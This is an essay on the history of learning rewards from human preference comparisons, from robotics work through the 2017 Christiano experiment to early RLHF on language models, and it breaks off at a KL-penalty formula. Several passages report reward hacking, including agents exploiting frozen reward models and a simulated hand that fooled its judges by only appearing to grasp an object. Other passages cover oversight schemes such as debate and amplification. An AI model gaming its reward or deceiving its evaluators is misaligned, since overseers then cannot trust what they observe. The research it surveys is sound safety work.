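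A robot learning from preferences has to explore what its actions do while also learning what the person wants. A demonstration that teaches the robot a lot about its surroundings may teach it nothing about what the person wants. The survey found several ways to choose informative questions, but no principled way to combine them with exploration of the environment and no thorough comparison of the existing methods.

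It also listed comparisons between behaviors that start in different situations as an open problem. If one clip begins with a robot standing and another with it already falling, a person may prefer the first because of where it began, so the preference is weak evidence about the policy. It reported that no known algorithm could handle this, although the clips in the 2017 experiment generally started from different states.

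Other problems came from reducing preferences to a single score. Nearly all the methods assumed that a person could rank any two behaviors, so they didn't work well when one was faster and the other safer. They also weighted every comparison equally. A choice between two slightly different ways of picking up a cup counted as much as one between picking it up and breaking the robot's arm. No method could guarantee that the worst outcomes would stay rare. The survey suggested giving more weight to comparisons that involve dangerous behavior.

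Combining comparisons with ratings and demonstrations looked promising, but little evidence supported it. In a 2015 study by Andras Kupcsik and colleagues, a real robot arm learned to hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. The people compared handovers and could also rate them from 1 to 10, and using both seemed to work better. But the results came from five trials, and Wirth and colleagues could not tell how many comparisons the robot had used or how close it came to the best possible handover.

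Finally, the field had no common set of tests. Researchers reused familiar problems such as mountain car but changed the noise, the features or the rules for ending an episode, so results on the same problem were usually not comparable. Most simulated experts also based their answers on a hidden numeric reward, which left open how well the methods would work for their intended users, who had preferences but no numeric reward.

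## The 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind experiment

Christiano and colleagues did not use the hand-picked features that earlier preference methods relied on, and they made it practical to collect large numbers of comparisons. They tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. These benchmarks already have a reward or score, which the researchers hid from the agents and used to measure their performance.

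To hide the reward from the agent, the team blacked out the score on the Atari screens, because a network could learn to read it. They also stopped the simulator from ending an attempt when a robot fell over, since that alone would have given the agent a hint that falling is bad.

### Three processes running at once

The method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, through three processes that run at the same time:

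1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behavior and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, declares a tie or clicks "can't tell".
3. The reward model learns to predict the person's answers, and the policy starts training on the updated version.

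The processes run at the same time, whereas in APRIL the robot stopped after every demonstration until the expert had ranked it. The drawback of running them together is that the reward keeps changing while the policy is learning to maximize it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had worked well with changing rewards before. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots.

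People answered more questions early on. For Atari, they compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy before the main training began. The rate of questions fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after five million steps. This schedule gave the policy a reasonable reward to start with and saved some questions for situations that only a better policy would reach.

### From choices to rewards

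The reward model predicts a reward r for each moment, based on what the agent observes and does. (For Atari, it uses only the last four screen images.) A clip's score R is the sum of these rewards, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = σ(R_A − R_B)

An Atari clip lasts 25 steps. If the model predicts 0.1 more reward per step for clip A than for clip B, the clips' total predicted rewards differ by 2.5, and the person should prefer A 92% of the time. The person never says which moment made A better. But clips in which the player shoots an enemy ship tend to be preferred, so over many comparisons the model can learn to assign the reward to the shot.

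Training minimizes the total, over all answers, of

−[μ_A log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B log P(B preferred to A)]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0, which gives the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, both are one half. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

Adding up rewards assumes that people judge a clip by what happens in it, but they might instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. A clip of a racing driver coasting in first place may contain more reward than a clip of a driver recovering well from a crash, even though the second shows better driving. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes a formula based on regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret fits a set of real human preferences better,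 but summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn from. The 2017 instructions probably reduced the mismatch, because they told the people judging Atari clips to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and look only at what happened next.

The team made two changes to the basic formula. First, they trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, then put their outputs on the same scale and averaged them. Second, they held back about 37% of the answers from each model to check for overfitting.

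Second, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. As Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write it, the predicted probability becomes

0.9 × P + 0.05

so it can never go below 5% or above 95%. Suppose the reward model is 99.9% sure that A is better, and the person picks B. Without the adjustment, the loss is 6.9 and the answer pulls hard on the model's scores. With it, the loss is 3.0 and the pull is only about 2% as strong. This protects the model from slips, but it also leads the model to mostly ignore a deliberate answer that contradicts a confident prediction.

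Psychophysicists also allow for occasional errors that don't depend on the size of the difference. Someone comparing two weights will sometimes give the wrong answer however different they are, perhaps because their attention wandered, so the fitted curve levels off before it reaches 0% or 100%. This gap, called the lapse rate, would be 5% at each end in Christiano and colleagues' model. They cite no source for the adjustment and say only that people have a constant chance of making an error, so the similarity doesn't show that they took the idea from psychophysics. The error rate they assumed was realistic, as Ibarz and colleagues later found that their own human judges gave the wrong answer 5–10% of the time. Akrour's team, in contrast, had assumed for the e-puck robot that the expert was never wrong once the difference was large enough.

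### Choosing which clips to show

To choose which pairs of clips a person will compare, the program draws ten times as many random pairs as it needs. Each of the three reward models predicts the chance that the person will prefer the first clip in a pair, and the program keeps the pairs where these predictions vary the most.

Suppose three models put the probability that a person will prefer the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10% for one pair, and at 50% each for another. Both averages are 50%, so a method that looks for close contests, like the adaptive pairing used in schools, would rank the pairs equally. But an answer about the first pair is more useful, because at least two of the models must be wrong and the answer will help show which. An answer about the second pair would add little, because the models already agree that its clips are about equally good.

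Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as APRIL did, but left that for later work.

### What people taught the agents

The contractors received specific instructions for the robot tasks. For the one-legged Hopper, they were to judge first whether the robot's center moved to the right, and to use its height to break ties. These instructions come close to describing the benchmark's own reward. The experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can communicate a goal that the researchers had already chosen, which is easier than finding out what people want.

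Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, compared with 3.65 minutes for a pair of exam essays. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also ran versions with answers simulated from the true reward.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robot tasks, although its results varied more between runs. With 1,400 simulated answers, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behavior that usually leads to reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer robots that were standing upright.

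These results from human feedback are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. Each comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs. One of the researchers also supplied the answers for two of the eight robots because time was short.

Atari was harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results were mixed:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning.
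- In Seaquest and Qbert, simulated answers eventually got close, but more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent improved a lot but never caught up.
- In the racing game Enduro, simulated answers failed because an agent acting at random almost never overtakes a car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained beat one trained on the real score with the same algorithm.

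Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. The clearest failure was in Qbert, where the agent trained by people never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing. Leike and colleagues wrote that the method failed to work at all in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

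Some of these results depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues, who included three of the 2017 researchers, replaced it with another (DQN) and used a single reward model. Their approximate scores with simulated answers were very different:

| Game | 2017 method, 5,500 answers | 2018 version, 6,800 answers |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
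| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The 2018 paper found that human feedback did not always help as it had in Enduro. Contractors judged clips of agents that had started from expert demonstrations, and their attempts to encourage good habits sometimes backfired. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

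Finally, the 2017 team trained behaviors for which no reward existed, judging the clips themselves. They used 900 comparisons for the backflip, 800 to teach a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars, though changes in the background confused the driver. These behaviors best show the method's purpose, but they are also the hardest to evaluate because the only evidence of success is that the videos look right.

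### What the feedback cost

The researchers estimated that training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing. The 5,000 or so comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon save little money.

Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team, but needed less than ten times as much human time because the clips were so short. They write in the proceedings abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions, but in another version of the paper they put it at less than 1%. The "less than 1%" figure is safer for Atari, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million training steps.

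### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the algorithm one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used simulated answers for these tests, so the results show how well the algorithm learns from correct answers but not how easily people can give them.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Human raters also needed a while to understand what they were looking at, however short the clip. Beyond a certain length, their rating time rose roughly in proportion to clip length, and the team chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

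Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, found a similar pattern with 300 simulated answers from each of two teachers. Clips of 1 or 35 steps led to faster learning at first, but progress soon leveled off, and clips of 50 steps overtook them. However, a simulated teacher needs no extra time to watch a longer clip, so this comparison favors long clips.

The team also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than predicting comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. The usual way to fit total rewards penalizes the square of each error, so a few clips with huge rewards can dominate training, while a comparison counts the same whatever the scale. For Atari, the researchers avoided this problem by reducing each reward to little more than its sign. Neither method was consistently better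 on those games.

The team used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent with them, but the team reported no measurements of this. The team's test supplied the model with error-free scores, so it can't settle how reliably people rate, a question on which examiners disagree.

Later work makes ratings look more competitive. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons and four other kinds of feedback in ten environments. No kind was best in every environment, but descriptions of groups of similar situations generally did best. In a study with real people in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants reported that rating robot behavior took little mental effort. The method used only the order of the ratings, which avoids the problem of scale, and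 it learned well even though participants' ratings differed a lot.

Asking people about the pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks than asking about random pairs. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit on Atari, and went back to random pairs because training several models was slow. But *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs clearly helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk, even though more of those comparisons ended in ties. Adikari and colleagues saw only a modest gain, and concluded that the length of the clips mattered much more than which clips people saw. Active selection seems to help on some tasks, but the method can work without it.

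The team also tried using a single reward model and removing the penalty on large network weights, but they didn't single out either change as especially important in their discussion.

In one test, feedback stopped early, so the reward model learned only from clips recorded at the start of training, when the policy was still poor. In Pong, it sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, so some agents kept the ball in play indefinitely. With continuing feedback, people would see these rallies and could prefer clips in which the agent scores.

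### How fragile the learned rewards are

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned the goal by freezing the ones from their best runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The new agents never did significantly better than the agents that had learned alongside the reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games they found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their scores collapsed. The researchers saw persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

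*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes such failures worse. The researchers collected 2,000 simulated comparisons while training a Half-Cheetah robot, then froze the learned reward model and used it to train new robots. Giving the first robot more training between rounds of comparisons made it run better but made the new robots perform worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled robot produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is seldom trained on the clumsy behavior every new robot starts with.

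In a simple grid world, a single reward model sometimes predicted very high rewards for places it had never seen. Averaging five models prevented the resulting failures. Different models tend to make this error in different places, so averaging lowers the false peaks. This is a reason to train several reward models even if they don't help choose questions.

A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons gives little warning of these problems. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on more than 52,000 simulated comparisons per task, then trained policies on the results without further feedback:

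| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further back was good, which is true only until the spoon reaches the mouth. The policy then learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The comparisons used to check accuracy were unlikely to reveal this error, because they came from the same kind of examples.

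In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found the same weakness in robots that search for a good plan at every step. Their planner made 256 variations of an existing policy's plan, scored them with a learned reward, and averaged them, giving more weight to higher scores. A harder search puts more weight on the top-scoring plans, so it also favors plans that the reward model overrates, much as picking the best of Meta's 27 chatbot variants would have favored a lucky one.

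The researchers trained the reward model for Half-Cheetah on 2,000 comparisons made by crowd workers. As the search became more intensive, the robot's true return fell from 480 to 262. With the true reward, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980, so the learned reward caused the drop. In another task, a robot arm had to open a drawer, and the existing policy succeeded in all ten runs. A light search using a reward learned from 300 human comparisons also succeeded every time, but more intensive searches failed in all 20 runs. Of the remedies the researchers tried, labeling the planner's own behavior helped most, which again supports continuing to collect feedback.

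Even with continuing feedback, people can correct only the mistakes they notice. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object, and the people judging the clips approved. More comparisons of the original clips would only have reinforced this behavior. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

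### What the team took and what they added

Christiano and colleagues were fairly open about their debts:

| Part | Stated source | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| The overall approach | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Neural networks replace a weighted sum of hand-coded features |
| Asking about pairs of clips | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Clips can start from different situations, and real people answer |
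| The choice formula | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | It adds up rewards over a clip and allows for random answers |
| Choosing questions | Similar to Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Disagreement between three networks measures uncertainty |
| Training the policy | A2C and TRPO | Almost nothing: they adjusted one setting, which encourages TRPO to explore |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites Luce, the psychologist Roger Shepard and Elo, but not Thurstone, any paper on search ranking, or the recommender research behind APRIL's questions. Search ranking and recommenders therefore influenced the experiment only indirectly, through Akrour's work. The team also replaced Akrour's ranking SVM, the part he had taken most directly from search engines, with a logistic loss.

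Christiano and colleagues said they had provided the first evidence that learning from preferences could be scaled up economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, while the simulated robots in the 2017 experiment had dozens. The Atari agents learned from screen images without hand-coded features. Scaling up required some new engineering, such as running the three processes in parallel and training several reward models.

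The Atari results support this claim better than the robot results do. As the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, the true rewards for the robots were simple quadratic functions of the robot's measurements, so a much simpler reward model could have learned them. In the Atari games, by contrast, the reward model had to learn from the images what counts as shooting a ship or missing a ball.

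## Which design choices the safety motive explains

Christiano and colleagues took much of their 2017 method from robotics, where researchers wanted to teach machines tasks for which nobody could write a reward. Christiano's team shared that aim but also worried about what a very capable system would do with a reward that was slightly wrong. If this worry shaped the method, some of its features should be hard to explain by the needs of robotics alone.

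### Training from approval

Paul Christiano began writing about human approval as a training signal around 2014, before working full-time at OpenAI. In one early proposal, an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action if the overseer thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano expected this agent's failures to be less severe than those of an agent with a fixed goal. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work, but an agent pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it.

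The proposal resembles TAMER, in which the agent also takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The 2017 agents instead maximized predicted reward over time, so they could accept a low reward now in return for more later. The experiment therefore tested whether agents can learn from human judgments, but it didn't test this proposal.

The main obstacle to any such scheme was the amount of human feedback required. Christiano discussed this problem in *Efficient feedback*, an essay from about 2015 on the website Arbital, using the example of a system that answers questions. Training the system to copy human answers gives it no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. It also won't learn to say it doesn't know facts that everybody knows, because the people it copies never need to. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both problems, but the answers change as the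 system learns, so people have to keep scoring new ones.

Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's scores and, at the same time, using it to train the system, which is the basic structure of the 2017 method. The essay also recommended active query selection and gave a reason to consider comparisons. An answer that deserves 8 out of 10 early in training may deserve only 5 once the system has improved, so people must keep adjusting their scores, but they can go on comparing two answers in the same way. The 2017 paper gave a different reason, which was that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

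The essay doesn't mention preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano may have thought of the learned evaluator independently and found Akrour's and Wilson's papers later, although a missing citation is weak evidence for this.

### A research plan with Atari and robots

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Christiano, Dario Amodei and four colleagues, divides the risk of accidents into five research problems. Two of them lead directly to the 2017 experiment.

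One safety problem is reward hacking. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make more messes. This can also happen when the reward is learned, because if the learned reward is far too high in even one direction, the agent may find that direction and exploit it.

The other problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work people can thoroughly evaluate only occasionally. An office owner may want the robot to do work that would still look good after hours of inspection, but nobody can spend hours inspecting every training attempt. *Concrete Problems* proposes letting an agent see its true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it the rest of the time. The paper draws heavily on another of Christiano's essays here. It also cites Daniel and colleagues' work on robot grasping as a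 version of this approach with direct human feedback, so safety researchers knew some of the relevant robotics research by 2016.

The proposed experiments started with simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, and then moved to Atari games, where the agent would query, for example, how many points it had earned when an enemy ship blew up. After that, people could supply the rewards themselves, and robot locomotion was a natural candidate for this. Christiano, Amodei and four others carried out much of this plan in 2017, with a pole-balancing task, seven Atari games and several simulated robots. The biggest change from the plan was that people compared clips instead of supplying numeric rewards.

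The match between the plan and the experiment is better evidence of the safety motive than the announcements of the results. OpenAI called removing the need to write goal functions a step towards safe AI, and Leike and colleagues warned that getting a goal slightly wrong could be dangerous. Laboratories can describe almost any project this way, but two of these researchers had published the same concerns a year earlier. The 2017 paper mentions misalignment only briefly.

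### What Christiano said in 2023

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) describes the project as groundwork. Christiano already believed in 2015 that training on human evaluations would run into serious trouble. People may be unable to tell whether an action has good consequences, and a system might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. More ambitious safety schemes also required learning from expensive feedback, so researchers couldn't try those either.

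Christiano considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people right away. The team ended up using both kinds.

Christiano gave this account more than five years later, while defending his own work. Critics had argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and hid problems without solving them, so he had a reason to emphasize the safety case. But his safety motive predates ChatGPT's success. *Efficient feedback* already contains the central argument that the cost of human feedback limits which safety schemes are feasible and makes them difficult to research.

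The team might have started the project out of sincere concern for safety and still built what any robotics group would have built. To find out, we can ask why the team made each of the main design choices, whether roboticists had already made it for other reasons, and whether later safety work depended on it.

### Choices that robotics already explains

Christiano and colleagues' first aim was to handle tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but not demonstrate it. Akrour and colleagues had started from the same problem with robot swarms, as had Wilson and colleagues with complex robots that are hard to control by hand. The safety motive adds another reason not to rely on demonstrations, since an agent that only imitates people can't become much better than they are. Robotics is enough to explain this choice, though later safety work depends heavily on it.

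The safety motive doesn't explain the use of short clips either. Wilson's team chose them because experts can assess them easily, and the 2017 team wanted to learn as much as possible from each minute of a person's time. Short clips are a handicap for safety, because a person who watches 1.7 seconds of behavior can't see harm that happens a minute later. Ibarz's team kept clips of that length for Atari, but most of the work that safety researchers eventually want to supervise takes much longer to judge.

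Strict limits on human attention were also standard in robotics. Akrour's team wanted an agent to learn from a couple of dozen rankings, and Wilson's wanted to ask as few questions as possible. The 2017 team was willing to ask thousands of questions as long as each took only a few seconds. It measured success by the share of the agent's experience that a person had to review, and by whether the answers cost more than the computing.

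The team's way of counting human feedback suits scalable oversight. If a novel takes eight hours to read, comparing two takes 16 hours. Making 5,500 comparisons, the number used for one Atari game, would then take 88,000 hours, or about 44 working years. An inefficient method might therefore be acceptable for Atari but hopeless for novels. The safety motive helps to explain why the team cared so much about its feedback budget, although other researchers had budgets too.

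### Real people who are not experts

The safety motive isn't needed to explain the use of non-experts. One stated aim of the 2017 paper was to let non-expert users do the teaching. Most earlier preference methods relied on simulated experts, but Knox and Stone had already used non-experts for TAMER because they wanted ordinary users to be able to teach machines.

The safety motive helps explain why this team didn't stop at simulations. If the purpose was to convince skeptics that human evaluation was practical, the experiment had to include the delays, mistakes and misunderstandings of real contractors. Amodei's advice fits that purpose, though Christiano doesn't say why Amodei gave it.

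Later safety research didn't always use human judges. Ibarz and colleagues used a program as the judge in most of their experiments because it let them run many more simulations and diagnose failures more easily. When a program supplies answers based on the game's true score, an agent can fail because the reward model didn't fit the answers or because the agent didn't learn to maximize the predicted reward. With human judges, the agent can also fail because the judges make mistakes or want something different from what the game rewards.

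The last possibility matters most for alignment, and it only shows up with real judges, because a program that reads the score would not make well-meant mistakes. In exploration-heavy games, the contractors in Ibarz et al. seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was heading in particular directions. This was supposed to encourage exploration, but it created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behavior.

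### Feedback throughout training

Christiano and colleagues concluded from their Pong failures that feedback has to continue while the policy learns. At first, this looks like the design choice that the safety motive most clearly explains, because Leike and colleagues called the chance to spot and correct undesired behavior a crucial part of any safety system.

But Akrour's robots also got feedback in every round. The expert could judge only what the robot demonstrated, and the robot needed the expert's latest judgment to decide what to demonstrate next. *Efficient feedback* gives a similar practical reason, since a changing system keeps producing answers that nobody has scored. Both reasons hold even if the agent doesn't exploit its reward.

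Safety concerns weren't even a clear argument for continuing feedback. *Concrete Problems* lists training a reward function in advance and then keeping it fixed as one possible defense against reward hacking. An agent might otherwise influence its own reward, perhaps by manipulating the people who provide it, but it would gain nothing from doing so once the reward function was fixed. The paper acknowledges that nobody could then improve the reward function either.

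The 2017 experiment gave evidence for continuing feedback in simple settings, where agents had no realistic way to manipulate their judges. The safety motive explains why the team cared about the failures in Pong and publicized them, but not where the idea of continuing feedback came from.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes the 2017 method's need for thousands of labels and constant human supervision as a drawback. This criticism is fair if the goal is to train a good Atari player with little human effort, but it is less persuasive if the goal is to catch behavior that nobody anticipated.

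### Removing hints from the environment

The changes to the test environments have the weakest precedent in the earlier work. The 2017 team stopped the simulator from ending an attempt after a fall and instead added a penalty to the hidden reward, so the agent had to learn from the comparisons that falling was bad. In Atari, the games still restarted after a loss, but the agent got no signal that a life or a game had ended.

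The team also removed a penalty on large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, from the standard robot rewards. People can't see torque in a video, so the system could not have learned this penalty from their comparisons, however honest or numerous.

Wilson and colleagues were less strict and let a designer choose the situations in which clips began. They suggested leaving out those in which the bicycle had already crashed. This is sensible if the aim is to get a working policy from few questions, because withholding help that the designer can easily specify would make the problem harder without making the robot more useful.

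Christiano and colleagues explained that these hints could confound their attempt to learn from human preferences alone. The changes suit a team that wanted to know whether people could communicate a whole goal through comparisons, but they don't prove a safety motive, because any careful experimenter might make the same argument. Ibarz and colleagues kept the same precautions, including the blacked-out score.

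### Similar work without the safety motive

Three other projects from 2016 and 2017 give a rough idea of what researchers were doing for reasons other than safety. James MacGlashan and colleagues trained agents with live human feedback, on the theory that people's judgment of an action depends on the agent's current behavior. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues asked volunteers to compare simulated drives and carefully chose which drives to show them. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann collected a comparison from a simulated expert in every round. Between them, these projects used human judges, active query selection and feedback throughout training.

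None of them trained a neural network reward model and then trained a deep policy against it for long periods. In MacGlashan's method, the agent learned only during episodes in which a person gave feedback. This would have been impractical for Atari, but it also meant that the agent could not spend days exploiting an outdated reward model. The 2017 team needed a reward model to keep the amount of human feedback practical, and using one made possible the kind of reward hacking that the team wanted to study.

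The comparison is only rough because three projects are a small sample, and their motives weren't entirely separate from those of safety researchers. Anca Dragan, who worked with Sadigh on the driving study, was also part of the safety center CHAI. In *APReL*, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) later described reward learning as a way to have robots "operate in alignment with what their human user wants", which roboticists can mean literally, without concern about catastrophic risks.

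The individual parts of the method for gathering human feedback had reasons and precedents outside AI safety. The safety researchers therefore seem to have differed mainly in how they used the method. They removed other sources of information about the goal and investigated what happened when the learned reward was wrong.

### Measuring the failures of learned rewards

Ibarz and colleagues continued this work in 2018. In their most useful safety test, they used frozen reward models and plotted the agents' rising predicted reward alongside their collapsing game scores.

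Researchers can draw such a graph only if they know the true score and hide it from the agent. In 2017 the hidden scores had served mainly to show that comparisons worked, but later they also helped to show how comparisons failed. On a task with no known reward, such as the backflip, researchers would see only the rising line, which would look like progress.

Ibarz and colleagues compared continuing feedback to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that fool a model and then train it on them. With continuing feedback, the policy finds the inputs that fool the reward model. Once the policy starts using a loophole often, the loophole appears in the clips people compare, they vote against it, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Even so, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong.

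The study also compared learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Qbert, the reward model trained on human answers did not capture small differences between short clips, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it matched the true score well over longer periods. A reward model can therefore be inaccurate on short clips and still be reasonably useful for training.

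Christiano's method alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because random exploration produced too little behavior worth comparing. The researchers therefore added human demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The combined method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, and its agents became superhuman at Pong and Enduro.

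However, continuing feedback protects only against loopholes that people recognize. A few white lines were enough to show people that OpenAI's simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object, but people judging a complicated computer program or scientific argument would need much more help.

### Helping people judge

Three proposals from 2018 were meant to provide that help. Christiano later wrote that many ambitious alignment schemes share ingredients with RLHF, most importantly learning a reward from an overseer whose judgments are expensive to collect.

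In recursive reward modeling, people train assistants to help them judge an agent's work on a harder task. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind presented it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), as part of a research plan for making agents behave as their users intend. To train an agent to write novels, for example, a developer could first train other agents to summarize the plot and check the prose. A person could then use their reports to compare two novels without reading both in full. These assistants also learn from human feedback, so the scheme works only if their tasks are easier to judge than the novel.

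Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which made the better case. The verdict is a pairwise comparison, like an ordinary preference judgment. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In the case of the simulated hand, an opposing debater could have pointed out that the hand wasn't touching the object. In the first experiment, the debaters took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which was a small neural network. The judge's accuracy was 89%, compared with 59% when the pixels were chosen at random. This was encouraging, but the debaters could only reveal real pixels, whereas debaters who use words can make false claims.

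In amplification, which Christiano developed with Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, delegates these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. The first tests used artificial problems, and a program replaced the person.

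Christiano had hoped to build a prototype of amplification with language models by the end of 2018, but later estimated that his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, also planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. These plans support Christiano's claim that the team saw the 2017 method as a first step. They also show that learning from a small amount of expensive judgment mattered for the next steps, since RLHF, amplification and debate all require it. None of the three requires one-second clips.

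Evidence from language models is more mixed. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges who followed a debate got 88% right, compared with 60% for people without help. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings to study chains of oversight, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones, which then supervise still stronger ones. They estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, and less than 14% in three other games, when the strongest model was 400 points above the original overseer. These games are simplified, but a method that fails about half the time would not be safe to rely on by itself.

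Irving later joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where in 2025 he and three colleagues published a sketch of how a company might use debate to argue that an AI research agent is safe. The argument depends on several claims that nobody has yet established, including that winning debates requires mostly honest answers. It also requires training to continue after the agent starts work, so that the agent stays honest in situations its earlier training didn't cover.

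## From Atari clips to language models

Debate and amplification both need people and AI systems to exchange arguments in words, which an Atari agent can't do, so OpenAI's safety researchers turned to language next. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, Amodei and Irving, call their work a step towards those schemes.

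### One score for a whole answer

The 2017 reward model added up rewards over a clip, whereas a language reward model gives the complete answer a single score. Each token (a word or part of a word) is still an action, but the reward arrives only after the last one. The reward model therefore no longer has to divide a person's judgment among moments, but the reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

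Ziegler's team also started from a trained model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters that had already learned to predict web text, so its first attempts were readable. An untrained Atari agent presses buttons at random, and people can still say which of two random clips went better. Text made by choosing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give them nothing worth comparing.

Ziegler's team built the reward model from the same pretrained network as the policy. This network already represented much of what a text means, so it only had to learn from the comparisons which texts people like. The team also tried using a single network as both policy and reward model, but it overfitted to the human choices. There were at most 60,000 of these, while the policy trained on two million answers.

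### A penalty that came from music

Starting from a fluent model creates a new problem, because training can destroy the fluency. Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward for each answer:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

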